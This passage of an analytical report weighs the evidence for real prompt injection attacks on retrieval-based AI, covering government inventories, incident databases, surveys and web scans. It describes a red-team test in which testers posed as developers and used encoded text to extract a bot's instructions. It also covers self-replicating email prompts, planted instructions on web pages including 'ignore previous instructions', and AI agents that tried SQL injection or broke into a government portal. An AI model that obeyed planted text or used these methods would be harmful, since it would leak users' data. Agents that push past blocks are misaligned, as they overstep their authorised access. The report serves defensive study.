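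The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies don't have to submit an AI inventory. Other agencies leave out AI that is part of a national security system. They may also withhold details from the public version where the law allows it, though OMB doesn't let them do this to prevent embarrassment. The published total therefore omits some of the systems that foreign intelligence services would presumably most like to manipulate.

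Even for a simpler count, of generative AI uses, GAO staff had to read the names and summaries in 11 agencies' inventories and ask the agencies to confirm the results. They found 282 uses in 2024, up from 32 in 2023. Of the 282, 84 had only a documented need and 75 were still in acquisition or development. The remaining 123 include retired uses, so fewer than 123 could have been running. GAO also found duplicate entries and empty fields, but judged the data good enough for a general overview. One of its examples, the Department of Energy's AskOEDI, answers questions about public energy datasets. It sounds like RAG, but GAO does not explain how it works.

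*RAGShield* (Patil, 2026), a preprint proposing a defence for government RAG systems, credits GAO with documenting 89 RAG-based services for citizens at 28 agencies as of fiscal year 2025. The reference leads to the same GAO review, which contains neither figure and no count of RAG systems. The review covers 12 agencies and takes its counts from the 2023 and 2024 inventories, so it could hardly be the source of figures for 28 agencies in 2025. Its nearest category is government services, which accounts for 15% of the 282 generative uses, or about 42, and includes projects such as document translation. Patil may have taken the figure of 89 from somewhere else, but it should not be used to calculate an incident rate until someone finds the source.

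Patil also describes USAi, a platform that gives all federal agencies access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing and property agency, launched it in August 2025. The platform makes it much easier for an agency to start using a model, but the agency is exposed to indirect injection only if staff connect the model to documents or paste outsiders' text into it. Patil gives no figures for either.

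The only evidence for the US states is a survey. Help Net Security reports that the National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO) surveyed 51 state and territorial chief information officers in 2025, and 82% (about 42) said their employees used generative AI in daily work, up from 53% a year earlier. The percentage counts officials rather than employees, so a state where a few hundred people use a chatbot counts as much as one where nearly everybody does. The survey is still relevant because the typical tasks include summarising documents and answering email, and in both the model reads text written by strangers. The published percentages don't show how often the software finds those documents by search and how often an employee supplies them.

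### The Center for Internet Security's warning

The Center for Internet Security runs the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which helps state and local governments prevent and respond to cyberattacks, so it should be among the first to hear of an attack on one. Its white paper *Prompt Injections*, published on 18 March 2026, calls the technique "likely an increasing threat" to these governments. According to the abstract, attackers are already testing prompt injection as a way to steal information and break into systems.

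Two weeks later, the Center for Internet Security's press release, *New CIS Report Warns Prompt Injection Attacks Pose Growing Risk* (2026), made a stronger claim. It cites "real-world examples where attackers used prompt injections" to steal credentials and internal documents, among other things. But Help Net Security describes four of the white paper's examples as proof-of-concept scenarios.

Two of the four are GeminiJack and the altered Amazon Q update from the last section. The third is a demonstration in which the assistant in Antigravity, Google's coding tool, read instructions hidden in a documentation page and sent pieces of code and a cloud access key to an outside address that the tool's default settings allowed. The fourth is Morris II, a self-copying prompt that arrives in an email, enters the RAG database of an AI email assistant, and causes the assistant to write more emails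 containing both the prompt and sensitive information. Government offices exchange a lot of email, so a working version could in principle spread from one to the next.

None of the four examples has a government victim. Amazon Q is the only one in which somebody tampered with a product customers were using, and it was not a retrieval attack. "Real-world" fairly describes that case and, at a stretch, GeminiJack, which worked on a live product. The press release gives the impression that thieves have already used all these methods, but the examples don't support that.

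The white paper's abstract attributes its claim about attackers to "open-source reporting", meaning published accounts. If the center had confirmed cases from its own members, it would probably have mentioned them, at least anonymously, in a paper written to warn those members. The attribution is therefore some evidence that no state or local government had reported a clear case to the center by March 2026. It is weaker evidence that no cases had occurred, since governments can only report what they notice.

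Logan Kelly, writing on the blog of the software vendor Waxell, says the white paper reports that documented prompt injection attempts rose about 340% in a year and that two-thirds of successful attacks went unnoticed for more than 72 hours. Neither figure appears in the center's abstract or press release. Both may be in the full paper, but Kelly traces the 340% to industry threat intelligence, so it would not be a count of attacks on governments. Without a starting number, the rise could also be from 10 attempts to 44 or from 10,000 to 44,000.

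### One published test, and what became of it

*Breaking the Black Box*, by the security company SentinelOne, describes the only public-sector test on record. The target was "EduBot", the company's pseudonym for an assistant that a government office had deployed to answer residents' questions about education. The testers could see only the bot's replies, not its instructions or design. EduBot refused direct commands to drop its rules, requests framed as fiction or teaching material, and attempts that mixed Arabic and English.

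The testers got past the bot's restrictions by posing as software developers and asking for output in a data format. The bot produced web code containing a phishing link, which it would not have written as ordinary prose. The testers then combined this approach with encoded text to make the bot disclose its instructions. SentinelOne calls the disclosure "near-verbatim", but this is the testers' judgement, since they had never seen the original. The recovered text did explain why the bot had earlier answered questions about how it worked as if it were speaking to a child.

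All of this was direct injection. The testers typed every instruction themselves and planted nothing in a document. It isn't certain that EduBot uses RAG. SentinelOne inferred that it does because the bot said it didn't have certain lists when asked for them, but a model with no document search could easily give the same reply. The test shows that a user could get one government assistant to break its rules. It provides very little evidence about what a hostile document would do, and it harmed nobody outside the test.

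SentinelOne adds that EduBot withstood standard attacks better than 80% of the bots the company tests, so the company must have tested many more bots than it has written about. If some of those also belong to public bodies, useful evidence already exists in private reports to clients.

Other companies soon exaggerated this test in their databases. Aviatrix, a cloud security vendor, describes it as an "incident" in which an attacker moved through the system, set up remote control and exfiltrated data. SentinelOne reports none of these steps, though Aviatrix lists SentinelOne's post as a verified source. Aviatrix's summary does call the event a red-teaming assessment, but the attack path below it is written as if a real break-in had occurred.

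SOCRadar's *Breaking the Black Box* (2026), a threat-intelligence entry that dates SentinelOne's post to 18 May 2026, lists the adversary as "Play" and the tools as Play and META Stealer. Play is a ransomware group and META Stealer is a program that steals passwords. SentinelOne's post mentions neither, but it does contain the words "role play" and "meta-questions", so software that matches words to known threats may have produced the labels. A researcher who gathered records automatically could count one harmless test as three events and attribute one of them to a criminal gang.

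### Government incidents of other kinds

A careless count of prompt injection incidents could also include several real incidents from 2025 and 2026 that involve both AI and government data. For example, a search for "AI", "injection" and "government" would turn up Kovacs (2026), *AI Agents Aimed SQL Injection at US and Canadian Government Sites*. SQL injection is the older attack on databases from section 1, and in these cases the AI carried out the attacks and was not their target.

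Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, found that AI agents had tried to hack US and Canadian government websites. According to TechRadar's *AI agents aggressively tried to hack US and Canadian government websites*, agents looking for school statistics made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site on 17 June 2026, and tried SQL injection after the site had blocked their other approaches. Transluce believes they were working on a question from a benchmark, a standard test for AI systems. On 28 May and 9 June, an agent searched Library and Archives Canada for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Playtech's *Agenți AI autonomi au încercat să spargă site-uri guvernamentale* reports that it made nearly 900 requests, 13 of which contained elements of an attack. All the attempts failed, and neither government found any sign of a compromise.

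Khaama Press' *AI Agents Attempted to Hack US and Canadian Government Websites, Researchers Say* lists other sites that agents probed, including those of the White House, the Justice Department and several states. Transluce linked some of the activity to groups of agents previously associated with OpenAI but would not attribute all of it to the company. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents used some US government sites in unexpected ways but said it found no evidence that they had reached non-public information.

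A more serious case occurred in Australia. Digital Trends' *Once again, AI agents tried to break into a government website* reports that an OpenAI agent broke into a government health data portal and opened files. Playtech adds that the agent reached source code, credentials and internal files. The record of prompt injection lacks a real intrusion like this one against a government.

These cases still don't belong in that record, because nobody reports that the agents attacked a government assistant. They sent requests to ordinary websites, and no government model retrieved or acted on anything. None of the accounts mentions planted text on a web page that could have triggered an agent's behavior, though this is possible in theory and would be an indirect injection against the agent itself. Transluce's explanation is that the agents were doing research tasks and pushed too hard when a site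 blocked them. That fits what they were looking for, which included divorce records from 1905 that would be of little use to a thief.

Transluce told the Department of Education about the June activity on 25 September, 100 days after it happened. These accounts contain no mention of officials noticing it earlier. More than 200,000 requests to a public website leave a much more obvious trace than one hidden sentence in a document that an assistant was supposed to read.

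In the last case, Madhu Gottumukkala, acting director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, uploaded contracting documents marked "for official use only" to the public version of ChatGPT in the summer of 2025, according to a Politico report relayed by TRT World. He had asked for special permission to use ChatGPT when most staff at CISA's parent, the Department of Homeland Security, could not open it. CISA's monitoring systems raised several automatic alerts in August, and senior officials reviewed the damage. Their conclusions are not public.

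An official chose to upload the documents, and no planted instruction was involved. The alerts show that the agency could detect an employee sending restricted files to an outside website. An assistant compromised by prompt injection might not trigger the same alerts, because it can send data out through a service the organisation already trusts, as EchoLeak did with Microsoft Teams.

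## What do incident databases, incident responders and surveys count?

Several groups have collected AI security incidents or surveyed organisations about them. Their results seem to conflict because they measure different things, and none is a count of organisations that suffered harm because their RAG system retrieved a planted instruction. In one survey, about a third of organisations had faced an attack through the prompt of an AI application. In a collection of more than 6,000 records, prompt injection ranks twelfth among 20 kinds of risk. According to a widely repeated claim, 73% of AI systems in production are vulnerable to prompt injection.

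### An incident collection made mostly of software flaws

OWASP ranked prompt injection first in both the 2025 and 2026 editions of its list of risks in language-model software. In announcing the new edition, OWASP (2026) said the research behind it was "drawn from thousands of real-world AI security incidents". *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) describes what seems to be the same set of incidents. Wilson founded and leads the project that writes the list, and Lambros co-leads it, but their analysis is not an official OWASP document.

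The researchers gathered 7,714 records and labelled 6,639 of them. About 95% of the labelled records (6,297) came from three public databases of software vulnerabilities: CVE, GitHub's advisory database and OSV, which covers open-source software. The other 342 came from AIAAIC, which draws on news reports to catalogue harms and controversies involving AI. A vulnerability record typically describes a flaw in a program and how to repair it, and can exist even if no attacker ever used the flaw. Most of these "real-world incidents" are therefore flaws in real software, and are of little use for estimating how many organisations were attacked.

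Many of the records are unrelated to language models either, because Lambros and Wilson searched the vulnerability databases for AI-related keywords. Three language models sorted the records, and by consensus 2,394 fit none of the 20 risk categories. Lambros and Wilson describe this group as harms from other kinds of AI, such as biased hiring tools and faulty facial recognition. But AIAAIC supplied only 342 records, so at least 2,052 of the 2,394 must be software advisories.

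Lambros and Wilson compared the ranking from these records with a survey of about 29 practitioners. Prompt injection ranked first in the survey, with a 90% interval from first to second place, but twelfth in the records, with an interval from fourth to eighteenth. The wider interval covers 15 of the 20 places, so the records are almost as consistent with a high rank as with a low one.

To measure agreement over the whole list, they used weighted kappa, which can be written as

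κ = 1 − D_o / D_e

Here D_o is the average disagreement between the two rankings, with large differences counting for more than small ones, and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The result was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the two rankings may agree no better than chance. The calculation could include only 17 of the 20 categories.

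The practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of the combined ranking and the incident data for a quarter. Prompt injection finished in the top three in 99% of the simulated rankings, mainly because of the vote. Its first place mostly reflects the opinion of about 29 practitioners, and the incident data pulled it down, so the ranking does not prove that prompt injection causes the most incidents.

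Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) covers a different OWASP document, a review of AI agents that draws on CVEs, vendor advisories and breach reports, so it may conflict less with the twelfth place than its title suggests. The article opens with a backdoored version of LiteLLM, a software package that connects many agent programs to language models. This version was downloaded nearly 47,000 times in the three hours it was available in March 2026. Like the altered Amazon Q update, this serious attack on the software supply chain did not depend on an assistant retrieving a document.

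### How the correction for labelling errors works

Lambros and Wilson did not rank the categories by raw counts, because the software that labelled the records made many mistakes. Two measures describe those mistakes. Precision, P, is the share of records filed under a category that really belong there. Recall, R, is the share of the records belonging to a category that the software filed there. If it filed C records under a category and the true number is T, then C × P and T × R are both the number it filed correctly, which gives

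T = C × P / R

Suppose the software filed 80 records under a category with a precision of 50% and a recall of 25%. Then 40 of the 80 belong there, and those 40 are a quarter of the true total of 160. Precision and recall are uncertain, so the paper's model treats each as a range of values and draws from those ranges 16,000 times. Categories whose error rates are poorly measured get wide intervals.

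Under the formula, false entries should lower a category's estimate, and only missed records should raise it. But Lambros and Wilson write that categories with low precision get large upward corrections. A later passage in their paper is more sensible, saying that two-thirds of the records in a category that looks busy may belong elsewhere. Their code and data are public, so somebody could check whether the model raises or lowers the estimates for low-precision categories.

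"Vector and embedding weaknesses" is the category closest to RAG, since it covers attacks on the vectors and indexes that a retrieval system searches. Its precision is 13%, the lowest of any category, so only about one in eight of the records filed there belongs. The software often confused it with "data and model poisoning", the category closest to corpus poisoning. Nearly all the records in each of these two categories come from one of the two groups of databases, and Lambros and Wilson could not estimate recall for either category. The formula needs recall, so the combined ranking places both categories by the practitioners' vote alone.

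A planted instruction in a retrieved document would normally belong under prompt injection, where the classifier's precision was 93%. But that category also includes direct injection, and the classifier gave each record only one label even if several fitted. EchoLeak began with a planted instruction and ended with data leaving the company, so it could reasonably go under "sensitive information disclosure", which ranks near the top in the incident data. Lambros and Wilson found that the classifier behind the ranking put too many records into that category. It also never used the out-of-scope label, although about 38% of the records that a person checked belonged there.

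The correction depends on one reviewer, the project's author, who judged 1,200 records. He first labelled each one without seeing the models' votes, and his labels differed from their consensus 75% of the time. After seeing the votes, he overrode the consensus in 553 cases, or 46%. If the 75% rate applies to all 1,200 records, he changed his label to match the models at least 347 times. He may have corrected his own mistakes, or the votes may have swayed him. The paper acknowledges that it needs a second, independent reviewer.

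Lambros and Wilson call the ranking robust because none of the four language models they tested as replacement labellers improved on it. But three of those four are models the paper names as its original labellers. Most of the entries being labelled are also software advisories, and a better labeller would not change that.

### Do the low numbers show that defences hold?

Lambros and Wilson suggest that prompt injection ranks low in the data because deployed systems actively defend against it, so fewer successful attacks become public. If this were right, the best explanation for the thin public record would be that few attacks succeed.

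That conclusion doesn't follow from the ranking. The databases would be missing attacks that a filter blocked, that nobody noticed or that a company didn't disclose, and any of these omissions could explain why prompt injection ranks about twelfth.

The chosen databases are also poorly suited to recording incidents in government and enterprise retrieval systems. Advisories mostly help people who run the same software, by telling them which version to replace. If a benefits office builds its own assistant and the assistant follows instructions hidden in a claimant's letter, nobody else runs that assistant, so the office has little reason to request a CVE number. Prompt injection might also rank low because other categories have many records, rather than because it has few.

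Lambros and Wilson interpret the same pattern differently for two other threats. Practitioners ranked the poisoning of an assistant's long-term memory fourth and attacks through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, seventh, but both ranked sixteenth in the data. Lambros and Wilson attribute this gap to the threats being new and not yet fully reflected in the public record. Nothing in the data shows why prompt injection should get the reassuring explanation and these two the worrying one.

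Their explanation may still be partly true, since the models in the competition described in section 1 refused most injected instructions. Measuring how often defences stop real attacks would require records of the attacks they stopped. Kumar and colleagues' Agent Incident Registry has a field for the outcome of safeguards, but they found that the sources gave no such outcome in 390 of 487 records. They add that people seldom report controls that work.

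### What the Agent Incident Registry adds

The registry is more useful for this purpose because it separates flaws from harm. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, vulnerability advisories, threat intelligence, press reports and court records. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record has a source and a supporting quotation. They excluded another 52 leads because they could not retrieve a source for them.

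The table shows how many records involved realised harm, first in the whole catalogue and then for assistants in the paper's main population. That population is the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action. A safety failure is an event with no attacker, such as a coding agent deleting a database on its own.

| How the event became public | All records | With realised harm | Assistants in the main population | With realised harm |
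|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in the wild | 110 | 92 | 3 | 2 |
| Safety failure | 92 | 87 | 4 | 4 |
| Responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 | 57 | 1 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 19 | 0 |

Harm occurred in 84% of the records from the wild but in under 2% of the disclosures and demonstrations (5 of 285). Failed attacks rarely cause enough trouble for anyone to report them, so the 84% does not measure how often real attackers succeed.

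Of the 83 assistant records, 76 are harmless demonstrations and disclosures by researchers, and seven (8%) involved harm. That percentage depends on how much researchers publish. If they had published twice as many harmless demonstrations and disclosures, it would have been about 4%, even with companies no safer than they are now.

One independent research site contributed 75 of the 336 records in the main population, none with realised harm. When Kumar and colleagues removed those records, the share with realised harm rose from 24% (81 of 336) to 31% (81 of 261). Without the ten largest sources, it reaches 40%.

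Kumar and colleagues warn that their counts are not estimates of how common incidents are, how risky a vendor is or how well a safeguard works. The counts have no denominator, and a single record can cover an attack on one person or a campaign with thousands of victims. Collection relied on English-language searches, so cases reported only in other languages may be missing.

The authors also disclose that their employer sells security products for AI agents, which could influence which cases they look for and how they label them. They plan to run a correction process independently of the company, but it was not yet working when they froze the data. A second reviewer checked every record but could see the existing labels, so the paper cannot report how often two people would agree independently. The labels do not favour the employer on the distinction between harm and demonstration, because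 it would gain more from counting EchoLeak as a breach.

### Databases with no field for the attack

Someone looking for RAG injections in the AI Incident Database would have to read its entries one by one. The database groups news reports about the same event into an incident record, and according to Kumar and colleagues, its labels for a system's autonomy and the causes of failure are optional. A search for "prompt injection" would find articles that use those words but miss any incident that a journalist described only as a chatbot leaking data. Kumar and colleagues also found that AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor do not explicitly record how an agent failed.

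MITRE ATLAS, a public knowledge base run by a US non-profit, mainly catalogues techniques for attacking AI systems. Kumar and colleagues group it with frameworks that organise risks and techniques, rather than with lists of disclosed events. One convincing demonstration can justify adding a technique, so an entry on injection through retrieved documents shows that defenders should prepare for the attack, but not how many organisations have suffered one.

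Researchers can still use these databases to find individual cases, but a count of search results would depend on the words journalists used. In aviation, for comparison, NASA has long run a voluntary system for pilots and others to report safety problems. Kumar and colleagues note NASA's warning that these reports cannot show how often such problems occur overall or provide a stable trend. People have far more practice reporting near misses between aircraft than strange answers from an office AI assistant.

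### OWASP's quarterly round-ups

OWASP also publishes short lists of recent incidents. Its round-up for the first quarter of 2026 covers 1 January to 11 April and contains eight entries, according to Claw Times, a news site that lists them all. The only entry with a CVE number in that summary is a flaw in Flowise, a tool for building AI applications. Attackers were using the flaw to run their own code.

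Only one of the eight, GrafanaGhost, appears as an indirect prompt injection. It targeted AI features in Grafana, a program companies use to monitor their computer systems. Claw Times describes it as an exfiltration path that somebody found. SoftwareSeni, a software company, writes that Grafana's AI components "exfiltrated enterprise observability data to an attacker-controlled server". SoftwareSeni's wording sounds like a theft, but neither account names a company that lost data. By the definitions in section 1, these accounts are evidence of a demonstrated exploit at most.

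The other seven entries describe considerable harm from other causes. In the largest case, attackers used Anthropic's Claude and other AI tools to help break into Mexican government agencies, exposing about 150 GB of tax and voter data. The AI was the attackers' tool, and OWASP classified the case under excessive agency and information disclosure instead of prompt injection. SoftwareSeni nevertheless mentions it in the opening paragraph of a guide to prompt injection, so a hurried reader could mistake it for the government case missing from section 3.

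The list also includes an agent that deleted a user's emails, a data leak through an internal agent at Meta, malware that used a leak of Claude Code's source as a lure, and a breach at Mercor, an AI data vendor, through compromised versions of LiteLLM. The last entry is a "double agent" attack on Google's Vertex AI. Claw Times describes the platform as exploited, but SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* reports only that researchers showed an agent with too many permissions could reach sensitive data.

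OWASP's round-up describes a "clear transition from theoretical risks to real-world exploitation". The eight cases give some support to this claim for attacks involving AI in general, but almost none for retrieval attacks, where the only example is an exfiltration path with no named victim.

The number of entries doesn't reliably show a trend. OWASP listed eight cases for the first quarter and six for the second, but it describes the second list as a selection and says the first was not meant to be exhaustive. The periods also overlap from 1 to 11 April, so anyone adding up the quarters could count GrafanaGhost twice, since SoftwareSeni dates it to 7 April. OWASP (2025) says an earlier edition drew on online sources and direct reports, and included both documented exploits and vulnerability research. Anyone could submit a case through an online form.

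### What incident responders could add

Organisations hire incident responders to find out how an intruder got in and what they took. Responders can examine logs, mailboxes and documents that outsiders never see. If a planted instruction had made a company's assistant leak data, a responder would be in a good position to prove it. Google's subsidiary Mandiant and the telecoms company Verizon publish annual reports that summarise large numbers of investigations or breaches.

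Neither the registry paper nor the accounts of OWASP's first-quarter round-up cites an incident responder who traced a client's loss to a document that the client's assistant had retrieved. Kumar and colleagues' search included threat intelligence and enterprise reports, so a published case like this would have had a fair chance of entering the registry. If they found one, it would most likely be one of the two harmful assistant cases from the wild that remain unidentified in section 2.

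The absence of prompt injection cases from incident responders' reports is better evidence that attacks are rare than a low count of software flaws, because responders investigate actual harm. But clients call responders only after they notice something wrong, and responders publish only some of those cases, usually without names. A responder who finds stolen files may also look first for a stolen password or malware, and never search the mailbox for instructions written to the company's AI assistant.

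Disclosure laws also affect which breaches databases record. Kumar and colleagues report that the VERIS Community Database, which gathers publicly disclosed breaches of all kinds, carries a warning that legal requirements skew what it receives. Where the law requires organisations to disclose losses of personal data, those losses will dominate the collection. If a planted instruction only led a benefits office to accept a weak claim, no personal data would have left the office, and a breach database would probably never receive the case.

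### What survey respondents mean by an attack

Surveys can capture incidents that companies never made public. Gartner (2025), a business research company, surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders in North America, Europe, the Middle East, Africa and Asia-Pacific between March and May 2025. Of these leaders, 32% said they had experienced an attack on AI applications that used the application's prompt, and 29% had experienced an attack on the infrastructure of their generative AI applications. Deepfake attacks were the most common, at 62%.

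The 32% corresponds to about 97 people. If Gartner had drawn its respondents at random, the usual 95% margin of error would be about five percentage points either way. The survey's wording creates much more uncertainty, because an attack that uses the prompt could be an instruction planted in an email, a customer typing orders into a public chatbot or an employee trying to get round a content filter. The phrase also covers attacks that failed.

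TechRadar's *Watch out* paraphrased Gartner's phrase as "prompt-injection attacks against AI tools", which is fair if that includes direct injection. Someone who quotes the paraphrase may well be thinking of poisoned documents, which Gartner's wording doesn't include.

A simple formula shows how little the 32% tells us about indirect injection. Let t be the share of organisations that outsiders really attacked through retrieved content, h the share of those that noticed and answered yes, and f the share of all the others that answered yes because of something else. Then

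share answering yes = t × h + (1 − t) × f

On its own, the survey's 32% is consistent with any value of t, the share of organisations that suffered an indirect attack, from 0 to 100%. For example, t could be 0% if the 32% had all met some other attack on a prompt, or 100% if every organisation suffered an indirect attack but only 32% noticed. Asking whether the instruction arrived in a document, email or web page, and whether anything happened as a result, would have narrowed this range a lot.

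The answer would matter for the explanations in section 1. The public record contains no clear case of planted instructions causing real harm, so if even a tenth of the 97 respondents had found one, organisations are noticing such attacks and not disclosing them publicly. But the survey has no bearing on RAG if nearly all of the respondents meant jailbreaks typed into chatbots.

Gartner (2026) later forecast that by 2028, 25% of enterprise generative AI applications will have at least five minor security incidents a year, up from 9% in 2025. This forecast counts applications, while the earlier survey counted organisations. If a company had four applications and each independently had a 9% chance of reaching five incidents, the probability that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.91⁴, or about 31%. The closeness to the survey's 32% is a coincidence, but the example shows that a low share of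 applications can be compatible with a high share of companies. "Minor security incidents" is also a much wider category than prompt injection.

Surveys with broader questions produce larger numbers. AI for Orgs' *AI Security Threat Report* states that 77% of enterprises reported an AI-related security incident in 2025, at an average cost of $5.72 million per breach. It credits the security company Teleport and IBM, which publishes a yearly study of breach costs. But SoftwareSeni gives IBM's estimate for the average AI breach as $4.88 million. The two pages must be using different editions or definitions, or one has copied the figure wrongly. SoftwareSeni adds $670,000 for breaches involving "shadow AI", tools that employees use without approval. An employee could cause such an incident by pasting a contract into an unapproved chatbot, with no attacker involved.

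### Where the 73% comes from

The most quoted figure on prompt injection is that 73% of production AI deployments are vulnerable to it. The figure appears on SoftwareSeni, AI for Orgs and the security blog Hive Security, in a post by the AI security company ENERGENAI, and in AppSec Santa's *AI Security Statistics*. Between them, they credit it to at least three different sources.

| Page | What the 73% describes | Source credited |
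|---|---|---|
| SoftwareSeni | Audited production deployments with prompt injection weaknesses | Cisco |
| AI for Orgs | Vulnerable production deployments | Cisco, *State of AI Security 2026* |
| Hive Security | Production deployments assessed in 2025 with exploitable vulnerabilities | OWASP |
| ENERGENAI | Vulnerable production systems | OWASP's 2026 Top 10 |
| AppSec Santa | Systems in security audits that showed exposure | SQ Magazine |

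The dates alone make the credit to OWASP's 2026 list doubtful. ENERGENAI's post seems to have been online by March 2026, and OWASP published the list in August. The analysis by Lambros and Wilson describes a survey of practitioners and a collection of public records. Neither involved auditing deployed systems, so the list would not normally produce a percentage of vulnerable deployments. An audit by Cisco, the network equipment company, is a more plausible source, but two pages that name Cisco are not a published method, and SQ Magazine is presumably repeating somebody else.

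The 73% figure may also have started as a success rate in a laboratory, which a writer then reported as a share of deployed systems. SoftwareSeni separately reports that layered defences cut the success rate of attacks from 73.2% to 8.7% in controlled studies. The connection is only a guess, since two unrelated figures can both round to 73.

Other figures on the same pages also conflict. According to Hive Security, only 34.7% of organisations had deployed dedicated defences against prompt injection, while ENERGENAI puts the figure for enterprise teams at 67%. ENERGENAI, which specialises in detecting threats to AI systems, also reports its own finding that 138 of 143 deployments with forbidden-word filters were open to a bypass. It attributes this finding to TIAMAT, which it describes as an autonomous AI analyst.

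Even a properly documented 73% would be hard to interpret, because a tester who tries more attacks finds more vulnerable systems. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of m attempts succeeds is

V = 1 − (1 − s)^m

The lowest attack success rate in the competition from section 1 was 0.5%. At that rate, a tester who made 260 attempts on each system would find about 73% of the systems vulnerable, and one who made 1,000 attempts on each would find about 99% vulnerable. At the highest rate, 8.5%, 15 attempts on each system would be enough to find about 73% vulnerable. These figures assume that attempts are independent. Real attempts are not, since a system that resists one wording often resists similar ones, but testers who make more attempts would still find more systems vulnerable.

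## Are attackers planting instructions, and do retrieval systems obey them?

Incident databases record harm that somebody noticed. Researchers can also search for the planted text itself, because much of it is on public web pages. Several teams did this in 2025 and 2026 and found thousands of instructions addressed to AI systems. Most were crude, and models ignored nearly all of them in tests. Attacks succeed far more often in the laboratory, where researchers write the text to suit the search and the task.

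### A count across 1.2 billion web addresses

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. This covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They looked for 3,963 phrases, which they produced by collecting typical phrases from earlier papers and demonstrations, such as "ignore previous instructions", and varying the verbs and nouns.

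A tutorial about prompt injection can contain the same phrases as an attack, so the researchers had to separate instructions from quotations. For each match they kept up to 1,000 characters of surrounding text, grouped similar cases, and judged by hand whether the text was an instruction to a machine. They skipped this review for matches in HTTP headers, the lines a server sends ahead of a page, because such phrases have no ordinary use there. In Common Crawl, 12,075 of 27,860 matches counted as instructions, on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts. Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, brought the total to 15,387. The researchers had asked those two only for pages containing the phrases, so the rate of about 8 pages per million is based on Common Crawl alone.

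Only about one host in 87,000 has any of these pages, but those that do have 34 on average. A company that copied a few whole websites into its corpus would probably import no planted instructions, but it might import dozens if one of those sites was among the 285 affected hosts.

Site operators had put 80.6% of the Common Crawl instances on their own sites. Another 17.6% were in material that a site hosts for others, such as job postings, and 1.8% were in comments and other posts by users. Fewer than one in five instances therefore resemble a benefits claimant hiding a sentence in a letter, where someone adds text to another party's collection. All the instances count as attempts under the definition in section 1, but "attacker" is too strong a word for a blogger who wants to keep automated visitors away.

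Two researchers then labelled the aims of all 15,387 instances. One text could have several aims, so the numbers in the table add up to more than the total.

| Aim | Instances | Hosts | Typical request to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the system | 8,894 | 1,864 | Return random numbers or endless repetition |
| Protect content or personal data | 4,093 | 1,795 | Do not reuse this page or train on it |
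| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 | 245 | Include a telltale word in the reply |
| Override the task, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Drop the current task and do another |
| Promote somebody or something | 1,521 | 139 | Praise a product, cite this page, write a good review |
| Exfiltrate data | 13 | 10 | Reveal secret keys or the operator's instructions |

54 templates account for 95% of the instances. The most common, a request for random numbers, appears 3,504 times. Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive and data protection as defensive, but the two overlap. One of their examples combines a request for random numbers with a declaration that anyone who trains a model on the site gives up their own intellectual property. Exfiltration, which would worry a company most, accounts for fewer than one in a thousand instances.

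Many of the instructions could not reach a model through an ordinary document search, because software that prepares pages for a corpus usually keeps only the text. More than half (7,887) were in HTTP headers, and others were in comments and metadata. White text on a white page would be kept, as it was in the claimant's letter.

Planted instructions tend to stay up for a long time. Of the affected pages that the Internet Archive had also saved a year earlier, 66% already contained one.

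### Google's scan and two collections of cases

In April 2026 Google published a scan of several Common Crawl editions. Its researchers searched for well-known injection phrases, used Gemini to check whether each suspicious passage fitted the surrounding document, and reviewed the results by hand. They sorted the texts into pranks, guidance for AI summaries, search engine optimisation, attempts to deter AI agents, data exfiltration and destruction. One site had text meant to lure AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. The few texts aimed at stealing data were unsophisticated, and the researchers found no significant use of the exfiltration prompts published by security researchers in 2025.

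Google reports that the number of pages in its malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, a rate that would triple the number in a year. But Google does not give the number of pages, and chance could easily explain a rise from 25 to 33. Chance would be an unlikely explanation for a rise from 2,500 to 3,300 if the pages were independent, but they often aren't, because one owner can add the same line to a whole site. In the data of Khodayari and colleagues, a single host accounts for 550 copies of one template.

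Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes 12 cases from its own monitoring and one that it first reported in December 2025. The December case was a scam page selling "military glasses", with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 attempts to make an AI ad checker approve it, some in several languages or disguised with invisible characters. Someone with a criminal purpose had evidently put effort into the planted text. Palo Alto Networks calls the case a real-world "bypass" of ad review in a heading, but also says it knows of no confirmed success against a deployed ad checker.

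The other 12 cases include instructions to delete a database, buy running shoes and send $5,000 through PayPal. The PayPal instruction also appears in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani's list for the security company Forcepoint. Sewani presents ten texts from live sites and concludes that the technique is "actively weaponized", but does not show that any system obeyed any of them.

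Some of the ten look less malicious than Sewani's labels suggest. The text classified as API key theft also tells the model not to reveal "the flag", the usual term for the hidden answer in a hacking puzzle. Another carries the comment "AI funnies", which Sewani takes for a disguise, but the text may really be a joke. Sewani also infers from wording shared between sites that somebody is supplying tools to several attackers. People copying a joke from each other would produce the same pattern, and Khodayari and colleagues, who found far more copying, say their data do not show coordination. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares the Google and Forcepoint reports and notes that neither team found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

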